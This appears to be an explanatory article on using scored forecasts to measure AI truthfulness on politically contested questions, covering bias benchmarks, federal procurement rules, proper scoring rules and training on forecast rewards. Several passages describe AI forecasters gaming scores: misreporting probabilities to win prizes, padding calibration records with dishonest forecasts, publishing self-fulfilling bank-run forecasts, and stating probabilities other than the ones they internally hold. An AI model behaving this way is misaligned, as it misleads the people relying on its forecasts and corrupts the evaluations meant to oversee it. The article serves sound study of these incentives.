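# Scoring AI forecasts to judge truthfulness on politically contested facts

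## The problem of judging AI on politically charged facts

Forecast-based testing is a proposed way to measure whether an AI model is truthful about factual questions that divide political camps. Testers ask the model for the probabilities of future events, then score its answers against what happened. The models are large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn from huge quantities of text and answer questions in ordinary prose. Most other ways to check their answers require somebody to decide first what the right answer is, and that decision is the problem on political subjects.

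Suppose a new US administration plans tariffs and tax cuts, and a user asks a model whether prices will rise faster as a result. The administration's opponents expect that they will, and its supporters disagree. The model answers that faster inflation is likely. An examiner who wants to grade that answer the same day can only compare it with other people's opinions, such as projections from the White House or the central bank, a survey of academic economists, or the prices bond traders pay for protection against inflation. These may well differ, and if they do, the grade depends on which one the examiner picks. People who think academic economists lean left will reject a grade based on the survey, and people who distrust the White House will reject one based on its projections. The source the examiner picks is the *arbiter*, meaning the person, body or source whose word graders take as the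 truth.

Arguments about inflation often mix questions of fact, cause and value. Whether consumer prices rose by more than 3% in a particular year is a question of fact. Whether tariffs pushed prices up is a question of cause, and two people who accept every published figure can still disagree about it, because nobody can observe the same year without the tariffs. How much inflation is worth accepting to keep factories open is a question of value, which no measurement will settle. A model can take sides on all three, but only the questions of fact eventually have answers that anyone can look up.

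A *contested empirical question* is a question of fact on which political camps expect different answers. One example is whether the number of people caught crossing the southern US border will go up next year. The definition excludes next month's rainfall in Oslo, because no party has a stake in it, and whether abortion is wrong, because that is treated here as a question of value. Causal claims are empirical too, but a tester has to turn them into something observable before scoring answers.

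### What graders use as a standard

The simplest standard is a fixed answer key. Somebody writes a list of questions with one correct answer each, and a program counts how often the model's answers match. This works well for the boiling point of water or the winner of the 2012 presidential election. On a contested question, whoever writes the key decides which answer counts as correct, so the dispute shifts to that person's judgment. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* adds that a benchmark can show whether a model gave the target answer but is much worse at showing whether its reasoning was sound. Forum AI has an interest in this criticism because it sells a competing method, but the criticism seems fair.

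That competing method is a panel of experts. Campbell Brown, a former television news anchor, launched Forum AI with a partner in 2025. According to Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025), the company draws on a network of more than 500 specialists and charges a monthly fee to evaluate how AI systems handle subjects like geopolitics and mental health. Experts cannot read every answer a chatbot gives, so the company trains language models to judge as the experts would. Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* describes the procedure. Staff give the experts draft grading criteria and real model answers, then look for places where reasonable people applying the same criteria reach different conclusions. They rewrite the criteria and repeat the exercise until the experts' marks are consistent and the experts recognise the results as what they would have concluded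 on their own. The language models then take over the judging.

Andy Hall, a Stanford political economist who advises Forum AI, argued for this arrangement in early 2026 in the company's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*. Hall thinks AI companies lack expertise in these disputes and have commercial and ideological biases. He also thinks a government that ruled on individual AI answers would exercise the kind of control over information that the First Amendment exists to prevent. He therefore wants the arbiter to be bipartisan and independent of both. In his view, a model should present the main claims on all sides when an issue is truly contested, and be decisive when the evidence is overwhelming. Under this arrangement, the panel decides which issues fall into each category.

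Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a benchmark that tested four chatbots on 3,136 prompts and produced 12,542 responses. An answer counted as flawed if it contained a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the chatbots failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources in 90% of their election answers, and that nearly 36% of those answers had at least one factual error. If every factual error counted as a failure, more than half of the election answers failed on lean or sourcing alone. A reader who disagrees with the panel about what counts as lean has little reason to accept that part of the result. Even when experts from both parties agree, they can be wrong.

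Two AI companies published tests in late 2025 that mostly set the truth of an answer aside and look at how the model treats political camps. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, running from a charged liberal one through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. On immigration, the liberal extreme asks why America is funding "racist border militarization" and the conservative extreme asks why the military isn't being used against an invasion. A second model, GPT-5 thinking, then grades each answer from 0 to 1, where lower is better, on five kinds of fault:

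- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to engage without a valid reason

The grades are based on OpenAI's own Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave. The worst-case scores for its older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models were less objective in response to charged liberal prompts than to charged conservative ones. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero.

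The five faults do not include making false statements, so a model could get the inflation rate wrong and still score well if its tone was calm and it represented both sides. The method also still needs an arbiter, because the grader must decide that more than one view of the matter is legitimate before it can penalise one-sided coverage.

The test in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses symmetry as its standard. Testers send the model two requests on the same topic from opposite sides, for instance one for an essay in favour of Democratic healthcare policy and one for an essay in favour of the Republican alternative. A grading model compares the two responses for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also records whether the responses acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refuses. With 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, the scores for even-handedness were:

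| Model (2025) | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The main grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a subsample. The two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. The models differed most when grading Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of responses in which one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

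Symmetry is reasonable to want from a writing assistant, and testing for it spares the grader from deciding who is right about healthcare. But it is a poor measure of truthfulness. If the evidence on a question is lopsided, a model that reports it accurately will give stronger evidence for one side, and the test will penalize the model for that. Anthropic does want Claude to be factually accurate on every topic, but this test doesn't measure accuracy, and the company concedes that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

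Another option is to let the public judge. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, described a study by Hall and two co-authors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in how popular models discussed contentious topics. This finding is useful to anyone who wants people to trust these systems. But perceived slant depends on the audience as well as the model, and a true statement can seem slanted to most people.

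### Truth-seeking as a condition of sale

In the United States, the choice of standard now has legal and commercial consequences. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed as Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025, restricts which language models federal agencies may buy. Its stated reason for acting through purchasing is that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice truthfulness to ideological agendas, as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

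On 11 December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), with instructions for carrying out the order. It sets out two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, must prioritise historical accuracy, scientific method and objectivity, and must state uncertainty when reliable evidence is incomplete or conflicting. Under "ideological neutrality", models must be nonpartisan tools, and developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into their outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

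Agencies check compliance mainly by collecting paperwork. At a minimum they must ask the vendor for:

- its acceptable use policy
- a summary document on the model, the system or the data, which often includes benchmark scores
- guides for users
- a channel through which users can report outputs that violate the principles

An agency that wants more assurance can ask about training, system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts) and content filters. It can also ask for benchmark scores for honesty or accuracy and the results of the vendor's own bias evaluations. As an example of a bias evaluation, the Office of Management and Budget gives testing pairs of prompts on political topics, the kind of test Anthropic had published a month earlier. Agencies are to make the relevant requirements material to the contract, so that they can terminate it if a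 vendor refuses to correct a violation.

The memorandum does not name a source or body whose account of the facts agencies should use. Hickok (2026), writing in the legal publication *Lawfare*, objected that it lets vendors evaluate themselves and puts little scrutiny on existing contracts. A vendor that shows its model treats both parties alike has given some evidence of neutrality but very little about truth, which is the first of the two principles.

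Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memorandum is still in force and will lapse on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*. In May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) made the department's own version mandatory across the department. On 20 October, the Pentagon issued contract templates and a reminder that compliance is mandatory, Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

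The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's common purchasing, has adopted softer wording. Its new contract clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, drops most references to "unbiased AI principles" and asks contractors for "reasonable efforts" towards factual, objective answers, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The government keeps the right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and contractors have seven days to report any material change that makes a model's outputs markedly less truthful. It is still unclear what the tests would compare the outputs with. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders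 react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

### The forecasting proposal

The forecasting proposal is meant to avoid having to choose an arbiter by asking AI models about future events. It draws on the tournaments in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others scored human forecasters, and it has five steps.

1. **Write the questions.** Testers pick contested empirical questions whose answers nobody has yet, and word them so that each must come out yes or no. "Will inflation get worse?" is too vague. "Will the US consumer price index for December 2027 be more than 3% above its level for December 2026?" will do.
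2. **Name the sources.** For each question the testers state in advance which publication or dataset will decide the outcome. This is the *resolution source*. For the inflation question it could be the figure that the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes in January 2028.
3. **Collect probabilities.** Each model gives a number for each question, say an 80% chance that inflation passes 3%. The outcome must fall after the model's *training cutoff*, the date after which its training data should contain nothing. Otherwise the model may be remembering the answer.
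4. **Wait.** Once the source publishes, somebody makes the *resolution*, the ruling on whether the question came out yes or no.
5. **Score.** A formula compares the probabilities with the outcomes, and testers choose one under which a model does best, on average, by reporting the probability it believes. If inflation comes in at 2.7%, the model that said 80% loses more than a model that said 40%.

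Proponents argue that this procedure keeps the examiner out of the political argument. Nobody has to decide now whether the tariffs are inflationary or whose economists are honest. The two camps only have to agree beforehand on a question and a source for the answer, which should be easier than agreeing on the answer itself. A model biased toward one camp will repeatedly assign too much probability to the outcomes that camp expects. Over a few hundred questions, this will lower its score and produce errors in a consistent direction that testers can measure. Accurate forecasts then serve as evidence that a model is truthful about the present.

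## How scoring rules reward honest probabilities

The last step of the forecasting proposal depends on the scoring formula. A bad one rewards a model for exaggerating or hedging, so the test measures those habits along with accuracy. In the 1950s, meteorologists developed formulas that avoid this problem. Two of them, the Brier score and the logarithmic score, are now common in tests of AI forecasts.

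### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Testers average it over all the questions, and lower is better. In the tariff example, where inflation stayed below 3%, the model that gave 80% scores 0.8² = 0.64, and the model that gave 40% scores 0.16. A completely certain forecast scores 0 if right and 1 if wrong. Levy (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* that a forecaster with no skill who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. Published figures are not always comparable, because some tournaments add the squared error for "no" to the squared error for "yes". That doubles every score on a yes-or-no question, making the worst possible score 2. Merkle and Hartman (2018) use this version in *Weighted Brier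 score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*.

The *logarithmic score*, or log score, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so it is easier to drop the minus sign and read the result as a penalty. The model that said 80% gave 20% to what happened, so its penalty is 1.61 using natural logarithms. The model that said 40% gave 60% to what happened, so its penalty is 0.51.

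The two formulas differ most when a forecaster is nearly certain and wrong:

| Forecast for an event that did not happen | Brier score | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

When a forecast is wrong, raising it from 99% to 99.9% barely increases the penalty under the Brier score but adds 2.3 points under the log score. A single wrong forecast of 100% makes the average log penalty infinite, however good the other answers were. Some people will think this is the right treatment for a model that assigns zero probability to a politically awkward outcome. But it also lets a few questions decide the result of a test, including any that somebody resolved incorrectly.

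### Why honest reports score best

A *proper scoring rule* gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they believe. If no other report does as well, the rule is *strictly* proper. A few lines of algebra prove that the Brier score is strictly proper.

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p, and reports q. If the event happens, the penalty is (1 − q)². If it doesn't, the penalty is q². The forecaster gives these cases probabilities of p and 1 − p, so the penalty it should expect is

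p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p

Adding and subtracting p² turns the right-hand side into

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the report, while (q − p)² is zero when the report equals the belief and grows as the report moves away in either direction. So reporting the true belief gives the lowest expected penalty. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports 70% should expect a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% adds 0.2² = 0.04, which raises the expected penalty to 0.25. Hedging to 50% adds the same amount, because it is also 20 points from the belief.

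Without the squaring, the rule would reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the plain difference between forecast and outcome, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for honestly forecasting 70% and only 0.30 for claiming 100%. Counting right and wrong answers has a similar defect. Many language models train partly on problems with checkable answers, where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that this reward is not a proper scoring rule and that a model trained on it will probably be overconfident.

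The log score is strictly proper too. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q, the expected penalty is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = p. A forecaster who believes 70% should expect a penalty of 0.61 from reporting 70%, 0.69 from reporting 50% and 0.76 from reporting 90%. Here exaggerating adds more to the expected penalty than hedging by the same amount. People who use the log score usually put a floor under the probabilities to avoid infinite penalties, but the score is then no longer exactly proper, as Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *AlphaBet*. With a floor of one in a thousand, for instance, a forecaster who thinks an event has one chance in a million gets the same score for reporting that as for reporting one in a thousand.

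Scoring rules reward honest probabilities only on average. Levy gives the example of rolling a six with a fair die. The right forecast is one in six, but whenever a six comes up, a forecaster who said 100% scores better than one who said one in six. Separating good judgement from luck therefore takes a large number of questions.

### Calibration and discrimination

Two models can have the same Brier score and be wrong in different ways. *Calibration* means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. *Discrimination* means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

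People can be well calibrated about world events. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions, collected over three years in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The forecasters were overconfident by only about 3%. Training and teamwork together cut that to 1%.

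The Brier score contains both qualities, and Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, showed how to separate them. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives a short derivation. Put all the forecasts with the same probability q into one group, and let r be the share of events in that group that happened. By the same algebra as before, the group's average Brier score is (q − r)² + r(1 − r). Now average over all the groups, weighting each by its size, and let b be the *base rate*, the share of all events that happened. The average of r(1 − r) equals b(1 − b) minus the average of (r − b)². This gives

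Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

where:

- **Reliability** is the average of (q − r)², the squared gap between what the forecaster said and how often it happened. Zero is perfect, so the name is confusing, and Merkle and Hartman suggest that "miscalibration" would be better.
- **Resolution** is the average of (r − b)². It is large when the forecaster has sorted the events into groups that turn out very differently. This is a second meaning of the word and has nothing to do with the ruling on whether a question came out yes or no.
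- **Uncertainty** is b(1 − b). It depends only on the questions, and every forecaster who answers the same ones gets the same figure.

The uncertainty term is also the Brier score of a forecaster who answers every question with the base rate. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) therefore treats it as a benchmark and counts a forecast as useful if it scores below it, which requires the resolution term to be larger than the reliability term.

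Suppose three forecasters answer the same 100 contested questions, of which 30 come out yes. The first says 30% every time. The second gives 60% to 40 of the questions, 24 of which come out yes, and 10% to the other 60, 6 of which come out yes. The third splits the questions the same way but gives the group of 40 a probability of 90% instead of 60%.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
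|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Says 60% or 10% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Says 90% or 10% | 0.036 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.186 |

The forecaster who always says 30% is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. If the questions concern crime, border crossings and the deficit, its answers don't help a reader judge which camp's expectations are better founded. The third forecaster is badly overconfident but still has a better Brier score than the first, and its fault is easier to correct. Zhu and Ebert, who write about weather forecasts, explain that statistical correction can always improve reliability but cannot improve resolution. Somebody who knows the third forecaster's record can read every 90% as 60% and match the second forecaster's performance, but no adjustment can make the first forecaster's identical answers informative.

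Good calibration alone does not prove that a model is truthful. A model could achieve it by being evasive, and good overall calibration can hide political slant when errors in opposite directions cancel out.

The split has a further weakness when the questions cover many subjects. For rain, "yes" means the same thing every day, but for a mixture of elections, prices and wars, its meaning depends on how each question is worded. Merkle and Hartman warn that calibration and discrimination figures change with these arbitrary labels. Suppose the testers reverse the wording of half the 100 questions, so that "Will inflation pass 3%?" becomes "Will inflation stay at or below 3%?", and that 15 of the 30 original yeses are in that half. The forecaster who always said 30% now says 70% on the reversed questions. The base rate is now 50% and uncertainty rises to 0.25, but the Brier score is still 0.21.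 The resolution term rises from zero to 0.04, so the forecaster appears to discriminate despite knowing nothing new. Merkle and Hartman propose averaging the split over many possible labellings, which at least keeps one arbitrary choice from deciding the result.

Calibration measures are also easy to game. A popular one, the *expected calibration error*, groups forecasts by stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and how often the events happened. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider events whose true probabilities are spread between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who reports each probability exactly will hardly ever state the same number twice. Each forecast is then alone in its group, where the observed frequency is either 0% or 100%, so the measured error is at least one third. A forecaster who says 50% every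 time has almost no measured error. Sorting forecasts into wider bins does not remove the advantage of always giving the same answer, which Hartline and colleagues found in all earlier calibration measures.

When events arrive one after another, a forecaster can also improve its calibration record by giving dishonest forecasts later. Suppose it gave a 50% chance of heads on 100 coin flips and only 47 came up heads. If it now gives 50% for six events that it knows will happen, 53 of its 106 forecasts at 50% will have come true, which is exactly half. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) describes this kind of strategy and proves that, for forecasts made in sequence, no sound calibration measure can make honesty exactly optimal. The Brier score penalizes the strategy heavily, because each of the six dishonest forecasts adds a penalty of 0.25, while an honest forecast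 would add none.

Hartline and colleagues constructed a measure that rewards honesty when a forecaster submits all the forecasts at once. It cuts the probability scale at a random point, compares the sum of the forecasts on each side with the number of those events that happened, and averages the squared gaps over all possible cuts. But it measures only calibration, so a forecaster who always gives the base rate will approach a perfect result as the number of questions grows.

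### Prizes and self-fulfilling forecasts

The proof that honesty pays assumes that the forecaster wants the best expected score and cannot affect the event. Both assumptions can fail.

Many competitions reward only the winner, which can encourage forecasters to lie. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of two forecasters who believe that an event has an 80% and a 90% chance. If both are honest, the one who says 80% gets the better score only if the event doesn't happen, so she thinks she has a 20% chance of winning. If she says 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which raises her chance of winning to 80% by her own estimate.

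Contestants may submit the forecasts most likely to win instead of their honest probabilities. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. He later explained that he modelled both the games and the other entrants' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no fixed rule for choosing a single winner can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. They propose holding a lottery on each event, giving better forecasts better odds, and awarding the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 100%.

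Awarding a prize only to the top scorer gives forecasters a reason to misreport their probabilities. A payment equal to a forecaster's own score minus the rivals' average also compares forecasters, but it keeps honesty optimal because nobody can change their rivals' scores. An AI company that expects publicity only for first place on a public ranking has the same motive as the basketball forecasters, and could train or instruct its model to make bolder forecasts.

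A forecast can also affect the event it predicts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, so a higher forecast makes a run more likely. In their example, only forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are honest, in the sense that each matches the actual probability of a run once it is published.

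When the Brier score is applied to their formula, an AI that publishes an honest 90% has an expected penalty of 0.09. If it publishes 100%, more readers panic, the real chance of a run rises to 94.6%, and the expected penalty falls to 0.054. No other forecast scores better. The scoring rule therefore gives the AI a reason to misstate the probability and to make the bank's failure more likely. It also favours some honest forecasts over others, since an honest 60% would have an expected penalty of 0.24.

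Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any strictly proper scoring rule can reward inaccurate forecasts when the forecaster can influence the event. In simple simulations, the best-scoring forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10 percentage points. For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed rule can make the error as small as one likes if the forecaster's influence has a known limit, but the penalty for a given error then varies enormously across the probability scale. No rule can make the error arbitrarily small for questions with three or more outcomes. They also discuss training methods that lead to honest reports by holding the world's reaction fixed while the model chooses its forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead has several forecasters compete for a fixed total reward, so that they no longer gain by influencing the event.

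For most contested empirical questions, there is little risk that a forecast will change the outcome. A chatbot's answer to a tester will not change how many people cross the border next year, for example. The risk is greater for published forecasts of elections, financial markets and bank runs, especially if they come from a system that many people consult. Testers can avoid most of the risk by keeping the forecasts secret until the questions resolve.

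### Scores for a model that nobody rewarded

Proper scoring rules support two claims that discussions of AI forecasting often confuse. The first, about incentives, is that forecasters who want a good score should report what they believe. The second, about measurement, is that forecasts closer to the real probabilities get better scores on average. The same algebra proves both. The term (q − p)² is the expected penalty for lying if p is the forecaster's belief, and the expected penalty for being wrong, whatever the reason, if p is the actual chance of the event.

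A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if the score has consequences for the forecaster. Paying people for accuracy can narrow the partisan gaps in their answers, but a chatbot's score in a typical test has no consequences for the chatbot. Unless a developer has trained it on forecasting scores, the rule gives it no reason to be honest, and the test just grades whatever number the prompt elicited.

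Oesterheld and colleagues note that the standard objective for training language models on text is equivalent to the log score, which is a proper scoring rule. But that objective applies to predictions of the next word. If a model has read a thousand columnists who put the chance of a recession at 70%, it earns a good score by predicting that the next columnist will write "70%", whether or not that is a good estimate of the chance of a recession.

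Some researchers tell the model about the scoring rule in the prompt. For example, one prompt in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) is for a medical probability and includes a warning that the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome will determine the loss. Describing an incentive in a prompt doesn't give the model that incentive. The model may answer more carefully because it has learned to follow instructions, but the proof that the scoring rule is proper doesn't guarantee that it will.

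A model may also have no settled belief to report. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probabilities that stock returns would fall within various ranges, with each question in a separate session. Because the ranges overlap, the probabilities should be arithmetically consistent. In one particularly bad case, a model gave 40% and 38.33% to two adjoining ranges but 81.67% to the two combined, when the sum is 78.33%. Andrews and Sarkar measured the inconsistency by the profit that a gambler could guarantee by betting against the model at its own odds. This profit varied about a hundredfold between models, from 0.002 to 0.199 per unit staked, although their Brier scores all lay between 0.197 and 0.216. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the inconsistency about tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar caution that the answers may not correspond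 to "true" beliefs in any meaningful sense.

There is more reason to take stated probabilities seriously when they come from stronger models. The Brier score is equivalent to an average over yes-or-no decisions made at every possible probability threshold, and *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this to compare the probabilities models state with the choices they make. Models made decisions at a series of thresholds, and the point where their choice switched was used to infer a probability. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 had a single switching point in at least 95% of cases, and their inferred probabilities were close to their stated ones. The match was worse for Llama 4 and for Qwen 3.6 without extended reasoning. Agreement between statements and choices makes it more likely that a stated probability reflects something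 stable in the model, although both could share the same political slant.

A model whose answers are closer to the real probabilities than another's will score better under a proper scoring rule over enough questions, whether or not either model has beliefs. But a good score does not show that a model was candid. A model that internally represents a 70% chance but answers 50% gets the same score as one that answers 50% because it has no relevant information.

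A bad score can also have different causes. Ye and colleagues divide a model's shortfall into an information gap, from failing to find the available evidence, and a reporting gap, from stating the wrong probability given the evidence found. They estimated both gaps for GLM-4.5-Air, an open model they had trained to forecast. When both versions were given the same articles, the trained version's Brier score was about 0.06 better than the original's, on the scale that runs to 2. Replacing the articles found by the original with those found by the trained version improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. A tester looking for political slant will usually care more about the reporting gap, though a model that searches only newspapers favoring one side will also gather slanted information.

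### Training on the score

A developer can create the missing incentive by using the score as a reward in training. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues tested whether the choice of proper rule matters in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (August 2026). The team included Philip Tetlock and researchers from Lightning Rod Labs, a company that sells tools for building forecasting data.

The researchers started with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and 8,041 yes-or-no questions drawn from news events between July 2024 and January 2026. One question was whether the March 2026 report would show US consumer prices at least 4% higher than a year earlier. The model saw summaries of news published before a cutoff date and forecast events 7 to 90 days ahead. The researchers trained five versions on 7,076 of the questions and kept the other 965 for the final test. All five had the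 same starting model, questions and number of training steps, and only the reward differed.

Besides the Brier and log scores, they used three less familiar rules, all strictly proper. The spherical score rescales the probability given to the actual outcome. The other two come from a family of rules that can be adjusted to weight some errors more than others. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on errors near 50%. In the table below, discrimination is the chance that an event that happened was given a higher forecast than one that did not, so guessing would give 0.5.

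| Reward | Brier score | Expected calibration error | Discrimination | Average response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| No training | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

The answer was yes for 28.5% of the test questions, so a forecaster who always gave that probability would score 0.204. The untrained model scored only slightly better. Training with each reward improved the model's score, and much of the improvement was in calibration. Four of the five rewards cut calibration error by about half or more, while discrimination rose by less than 0.03 in every case.

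With one training run per version, the log reward produced the best calibration and the Brier reward the best discrimination. When Turtel and colleagues repeated these two conditions three times each, average discrimination was identical at 0.7395. Average calibration error was still lower with the log reward (0.043) than with the Brier reward (0.066), though the worst log run was less well calibrated than the best Brier run. The Brier reward's apparent advantage in discrimination was therefore probably luck, but its disadvantage in calibration may be real.

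A more detailed statistical analysis did find a difference that persisted across the repeated runs. It divides forecasting error into bias (consistently guessing too high or too low), lack of information about the outcome, and noise (variation unrelated to the outcome). Models trained on the Brier score had more information, while models trained on the log score had less bias and less noise. These results are estimates from a statistical model of how forecasts arise, so they deserve less confidence than the raw scores. The distinction between bias and noise matters in practice because averaging several answers to the same question reduces noise but not bias.

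Rules with the same ideal optimum produced different forecasters because 200 training steps on a few thousand questions were not enough to reach it. A proof that a rule is proper establishes which report has the best expected score, but not how training moves a model towards that report. At each step, the model produced eight forecasts for the same question, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely in future. How much each forecast's likelihood changed depended on the shape of the scoring rule.

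When an event happens, a forecast of 10% beats one of 1% by 2.30 points under the log score, while 50% beats 40% by only 0.22. Under the Brier score, the same gaps are 0.17 and 0.11. Training on the log score therefore mainly corrects forecasts that were far too low. Beta(8,8) instead gives most weight to differences near 50%, so a model trained on it gains little by distinguishing between 5% and 15%. This may explain the model's poor calibration on a set where most events don't happen.

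Turtel and colleagues' general explanation is that the rules give different learning signals, but they did not test this separately from other causes. The amount the versions wrote before answering also differed by a factor of about seven, so some had more computation. Chance also matters when each event supplies only one outcome. Levy trained a small model on arithmetic problems whose answers had been replaced by weighted coin flips. In one run the model learned nearly as well as from the true answers, but in another, with different flips, it did little better than with no useful feedback.

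The training method can destroy the incentive that the scoring rule provides. Turtel and colleagues deliberately left out a step, common in a method called GRPO, that divides the rewards in each group by their spread. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, had tested this step by rewarding models with the log score for predicting random yes-or-no outcomes in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. With the division, the models gave the lowest available probability whenever the true figure was below 50% and the highest whenever it was above. Their calibration error was 0.24, compared with 0.002 without the division. A language model trained to predict the results of gene experiments behaved similarly, with errors of 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it.

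This happens because, once a model leans towards yes, its sampled forecasts get very different log scores when the answer is no and fairly similar ones when the answer is yes. Dividing by the spread of these scores therefore shrinks the penalty for being confidently wrong more than the reward for being confidently right. The model becomes more confident, which increases the difference in spread and makes the next step push it further.

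Combining a proper score with another reward can also encourage wrong answers. Developers who want a model to answer correctly and state its confidence honestly may add the log score to a bonus for being right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) shows that the model can then get a higher reward by choosing an answer that is less likely to be correct. With a bonus of 1 and honestly reported confidence, an answer with a 20% chance of being right gets −0.30 on average. An answer with a 1% chance gets −0.05, because the model can be almost sure that it is wrong. The Brier score avoids this problem because the total reward always rises with the chance of being right.

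Ye and colleagues found that dividing by the spread did the same damage when they trained GLM-4.5-Air on real events from Polymarket, a betting site. Both the Brier and log scores got worse. Under Murphy's split, most of the loss came from reliability. The model's favoured outcome came true about as often as before, so a test that only counted correct predictions would have missed the problem.

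## Questions whose answers the model cannot have seen

A forecasting score is evidence of good judgement only if the model did not already know the outcome. A model whose training data includes last year's inflation figure can repeat it and get a Brier score close to zero, even if it would have made a badly slanted forecast at the start of the year.

The arbiter problem also returns if the model has already seen the outcome. Its training data contains particular accounts of the event, and on contested subjects those accounts depend on which outlets the developer collected. Grading the model's recall is then an ordinary fact quiz, with the usual dispute over who decides the correct answers.

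Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found that language models could recall exact economic and financial figures from before their training cutoffs, but not from afterwards. They argue that nobody can measure forecasting skill on the earlier period, because a correct answer there could come from skill or memory.

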